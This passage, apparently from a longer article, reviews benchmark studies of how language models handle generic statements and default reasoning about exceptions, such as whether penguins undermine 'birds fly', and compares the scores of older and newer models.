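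They then added a classifier that labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. It should label "penguins can't fly" as "neither" when the other sentence is "birds can fly". Keeping only the candidates labelled as contradictions raised the proportion of valid exceptions among the top-ranked candidates from 63 to 84 per cent. This filter should have removed valid exceptions, but it kept them because the classifier treated "birds can fly" much like "all birds can fly".

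### "Birds fly", asked a second time

*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) tested seven open chat models, most of them from 2023, for the same confusion. Each prompt included an earlier exchange in which the model had agreed that a generic, such as "Birds fly", was true. The next message gave an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly", and asked again whether the generic was true. Control prompts replaced the exception with a conforming case ("Owls fly") or an unrelated sentence, such as one about using hoes to cut grass.

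Leidinger and colleagues used two sets of generics and kept only those that the model under test accepted at first, so agreement in both sets started at 100 per cent. The everyday set came from Allaway and colleagues. The abstract set had sentences such as "Birds have property P", followed by exceptions such as "Eagles do not have property P".

| Added sentence | Agreement, everyday generics | Agreement, "property P" |
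|---|---|---|
| Exception | Significantly lower in all seven models | 0% in Llama 2, Mixtral, Starling and WizardLM |
| Conforming case | Still high, but significantly lower in all seven | Above 90% in Mistral, OpenHermes and WizardLM; below 10% in Mixtral |
| Unrelated sentence | Below 50% in Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and Zephyr | Below 20% in Llama 2, Mixtral, Starling, WizardLM and Zephyr |

The exception should cancel the conclusion that penguins fly but leave the premise "birds fly" in place. A model that withdraws "birds fly" treats it as "all birds fly", and loses its reason to expect that an unfamiliar bird flies. Leidinger and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They correctly write in their introduction that a classical reasoner would reject the generic on hearing of penguins, but in their abstract they describe the models' behaviour as in accordance with human nonmonotonic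 reasoning.

The mistake is clearest for everyday generics, where the exception is usually common knowledge. With "property P", the model has no grounds for its first yes, and the only evidence it gets is that eagles lack the property, so answering no after that is defensible.

The controls also show that a strict reading can't be the whole explanation, since a sentence about hoes can't be a counterexample to a claim about birds. Some models may simply change their answer when asked a question again. When Leidinger and colleagues asked again about generics that the models had at first *rejected*, agreement rose, even after an exception or an unrelated sentence. But repetition doesn't explain everything either, because exceptions also lowered agreement considerably in a version of the everyday test without the earlier exchange.

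OpenHermes gives the clearest evidence. Its agreement stayed above 85 per cent after unrelated sentences in both sets. For "Birds have property P" and "Mammals have property P", it agreed after every conforming or unrelated sentence and disagreed after an exception. A model would behave this way if it read the generic as "all".

### Twenty patterns of default reasoning

Leidinger and colleagues asked models about the rule itself, while Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked them what follows from it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, the newest from 2024, on 20 patterns of inference from the literature on default logic. Each pattern had 20 versions with real categories and 20 with invented ones, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean" and "Sue is a zarpie". The model had to answer yes or no to whether we can defeasibly infer the conclusion.

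Several patterns test whether a model ignores irrelevant information. Given "Heavy blocks are located on the table", "Blocks A and B are heavy" and "A is not on the table", we should still infer that B is on the table. A harder version adds that B is red, and in another we are told only that A may be an exception. Other patterns contain no exception, just an irrelevant fact ("Tweety is a sparrow") or an irrelevant default ("Whales swim").

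In linear inheritance, defaults override each other down a chain:

- Animals do not fly.
- Birds are animals, and birds fly.
- Ostriches are birds, and ostriches do not fly.

The right conclusions are that animals other than birds don't fly and that birds other than ostriches do. Reading the three statements about flight as strict leads to a contradiction at each step. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested this pattern but left it out of their main average, which covers 15 patterns they consider uncontroversial.

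They tried three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question after a few solved examples, and the question with an instruction to think step by step before answering. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Model | Bare question | After solved examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | 95.5% | 80.9% |
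| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7% | 95.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 36.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 6.5% | 20.3% | 69.3% |

Thinking step by step lowered scores by an average of 11 points among models that scored above 75 per cent when given the question alone. The effect varied widely, and both versions of GPT-4o improved.

The right answer is "yes" in 12 of the 15 patterns, so a model that always said yes would score about 80 per cent, and one that always said no would score about 20. The 50 per cent that Kirkpatrick and Sterken give as the score for guessing is therefore too low a baseline. Phi-2 scored 80.1 per cent and Code Llama 7B 19.9, so each may have given the same answer to nearly every question. A fixed answer can't explain the best scores, because a model that scores 96 per cent overall must get at least about four-fifths of the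 "no" questions right.

### Too strict, or too quick to give up?

The errors go in both directions. To test whether models treat defaults as strict, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked instead whether the conclusion *deductively* follows. The correct answer is now no for "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", because David may be an exception, but yes if the first premise is "All dogs have a tail". The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers across all 28 models, with the correct answer in the heading.

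| Pattern | Generic, "defeasibly infer" (yes) | Generic, "deductively follow" (no) | "All", "deductively follow" (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David is a dog, so he has a tail | 80.5 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| Mary has no driving licence, so she is not an adult | 80.3 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| With an idle fact | 75.8 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| With an idle default | 73.0 | 69.9 | 65.4 |

On average, the models were about as likely to answer that David's tail follows deductively from a generic statement as from a universal one with "all". Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most models either confuse the two kinds of inference or read generics as universals. They also note that some models may answer yes regardless. The averages include those models, so the table shows little about the best ones.

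Models also drop defaults too readily. In the simplest pattern, about dogs and tails, the average score was 80.5 per cent. When the premises mentioned another individual that was, or might be, an exception, the average fell to between 59 and 62 per cent. For example, when one block was not on the table, many models failed to conclude that the other block was on it by default. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored well below 50 per cent on this pattern, and GPT-4o from May 2024 scored about 50.

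Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong step-by-step answers of three models and found cases that explain how the two errors are connected. In one, the premises were that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank is a hummingbird that doesn't, and that Henry is a quick hummingbird. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly ignored Henry's speed, but wrote that Frank "contradicts the general statement" and did not infer that Henry drinks nectar. A reader who takes a generic as universal has to abandon it at the first exception, so reading a generic too strictly can lead directly to giving it up too soon. Gemini also took "defeasible" to mean that the conclusion could be false and rejected it for that reason, although every default conclusion could be false.

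### Results for newer models

The models in these studies are out of date. Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer, which goes further than adding "think step by step" to a prompt.

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and the Gemma 4 family. Their program generates conversations about invented categories such as "Kitylu". Each conversation begins with rules and a question, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown. In the inheritance conversations, a new fact may block a property for the category in question, or it may concern a neighbouring branch of the hierarchy and change nothing.

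The newer models were much better at ignoring irrelevant facts. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B wrongly changed their answer after fewer than 1 per cent of the facts about other branches, while Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, did so after 36 per cent. GPT-5.1, which ran without extended reasoning, answered 93 and 97 per cent of questions correctly on the easier versions of two kinds of hierarchy, a single chain and a branching one, and between 70 and 81 per cent on the harder versions.

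Its main weakness was keeping an answer after a new fact had defeated it. Sadhu and colleagues took the cases where a model had just answered yes and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. The table gives the difference in percentage points. A large difference means that the model handled support well but failed to revise its answer when it should have.

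| Model | Chains of default rules | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, standard | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 67 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 1 | 7 |

On the default rules, GPT-5.1 revised its conclusion correctly in only 3.5 per cent of the cases that required a revision. GPT-5-mini identified 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right new answer in only 20 per cent of those cases. It did well on inheritance, so a model can handle "Kitylus are an exception" and still fail when the exception arises in a longer chain of rules with competing sources. Extended reasoning helped Qwen3-32B greatly, but GPT-5-mini's results show that reasoning doesn't always solve the problem.

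Models from 2026 still have difficulty with larger formal problems. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,440 problems that mix strict and defeasible rules with rankings of which argument wins. In some, the model has to predict every claim that changes after an update. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45 per cent of these completely, and Gemma 4 31B improved from 14 to 27 per cent with reasoning on. Because one mistake anywhere in a long answer makes it wrong, these scores don't mean that the models would fail on simple exceptions such as penguins. Deveci and colleagues also raised a small Qwen model's score on new problems from 20 to 53 per cent by training it on problems of this type.

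In a task closer to that of Allaway and colleagues, *ABD* (2026) has models write a rule that picks out the exceptions to a default. Stronger models soon reach the maximum score if the rule only has to be valid, so the benchmark also rewards compact rules. Neither Sadhu and colleagues nor Deveci and colleagues tested an Anthropic model or an OpenAI model later than GPT-5.1, so their scores don't measure the best current models.

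### Right answers from different sources

Even when all the premises are stated, a model can still rely on stored facts about penguins. Stating them also lets it answer without deciding which rule takes precedence. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's penguin pattern includes both "Tweety is a penguin" and "Penguins don't fly", so a model can match these two premises and ignore the rule about birds.

Invented categories prevent a model from relying on stored facts. Using them appears to have made little difference for Kirkpatrick and Sterken, who found an average correlation of 0.95 between the models' answers about real and invented categories. But a model has no learned vector for zarpies that could lie inside the one for animals. It has only a sentence in the prompt that puts one category under another, and it could handle that sentence well however it arranges "penguin" and "bird". Tests therefore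 tell us less about the containment a model learned in training as they get better at excluding memory.

Written-out reasoning causes a similar difficulty. A model can write "penguins are birds", then "the rule about penguins is more specific", and then the conclusion, drawing on the earlier lines at each step. The text then supplies both the strict link and the override, so the model could reason correctly even if "penguin" projected only weakly onto the bird direction.

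A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In one of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's examples, GPT-4 had to decide whether snerfs who are quandles are happy, given that snerfs are happy and quandles are not. It correctly answered no, but it took the premises to mean that *all* snerfs are happy and that no quandles are, and then found a contradiction. A strict reading and a default reading lead to the same answer here.

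Wrong answers are no better as evidence about geometry. Qwen3-32B has the same weights, and so the same unembedding vectors, whether its reasoning is on or off. With reasoning off, it was 67 points worse at accepting defeat than at accepting support, but with reasoning on, the difference almost disappeared. Inferring the encoding from the answers would therefore mean attributing two different encodings to the same vectors.
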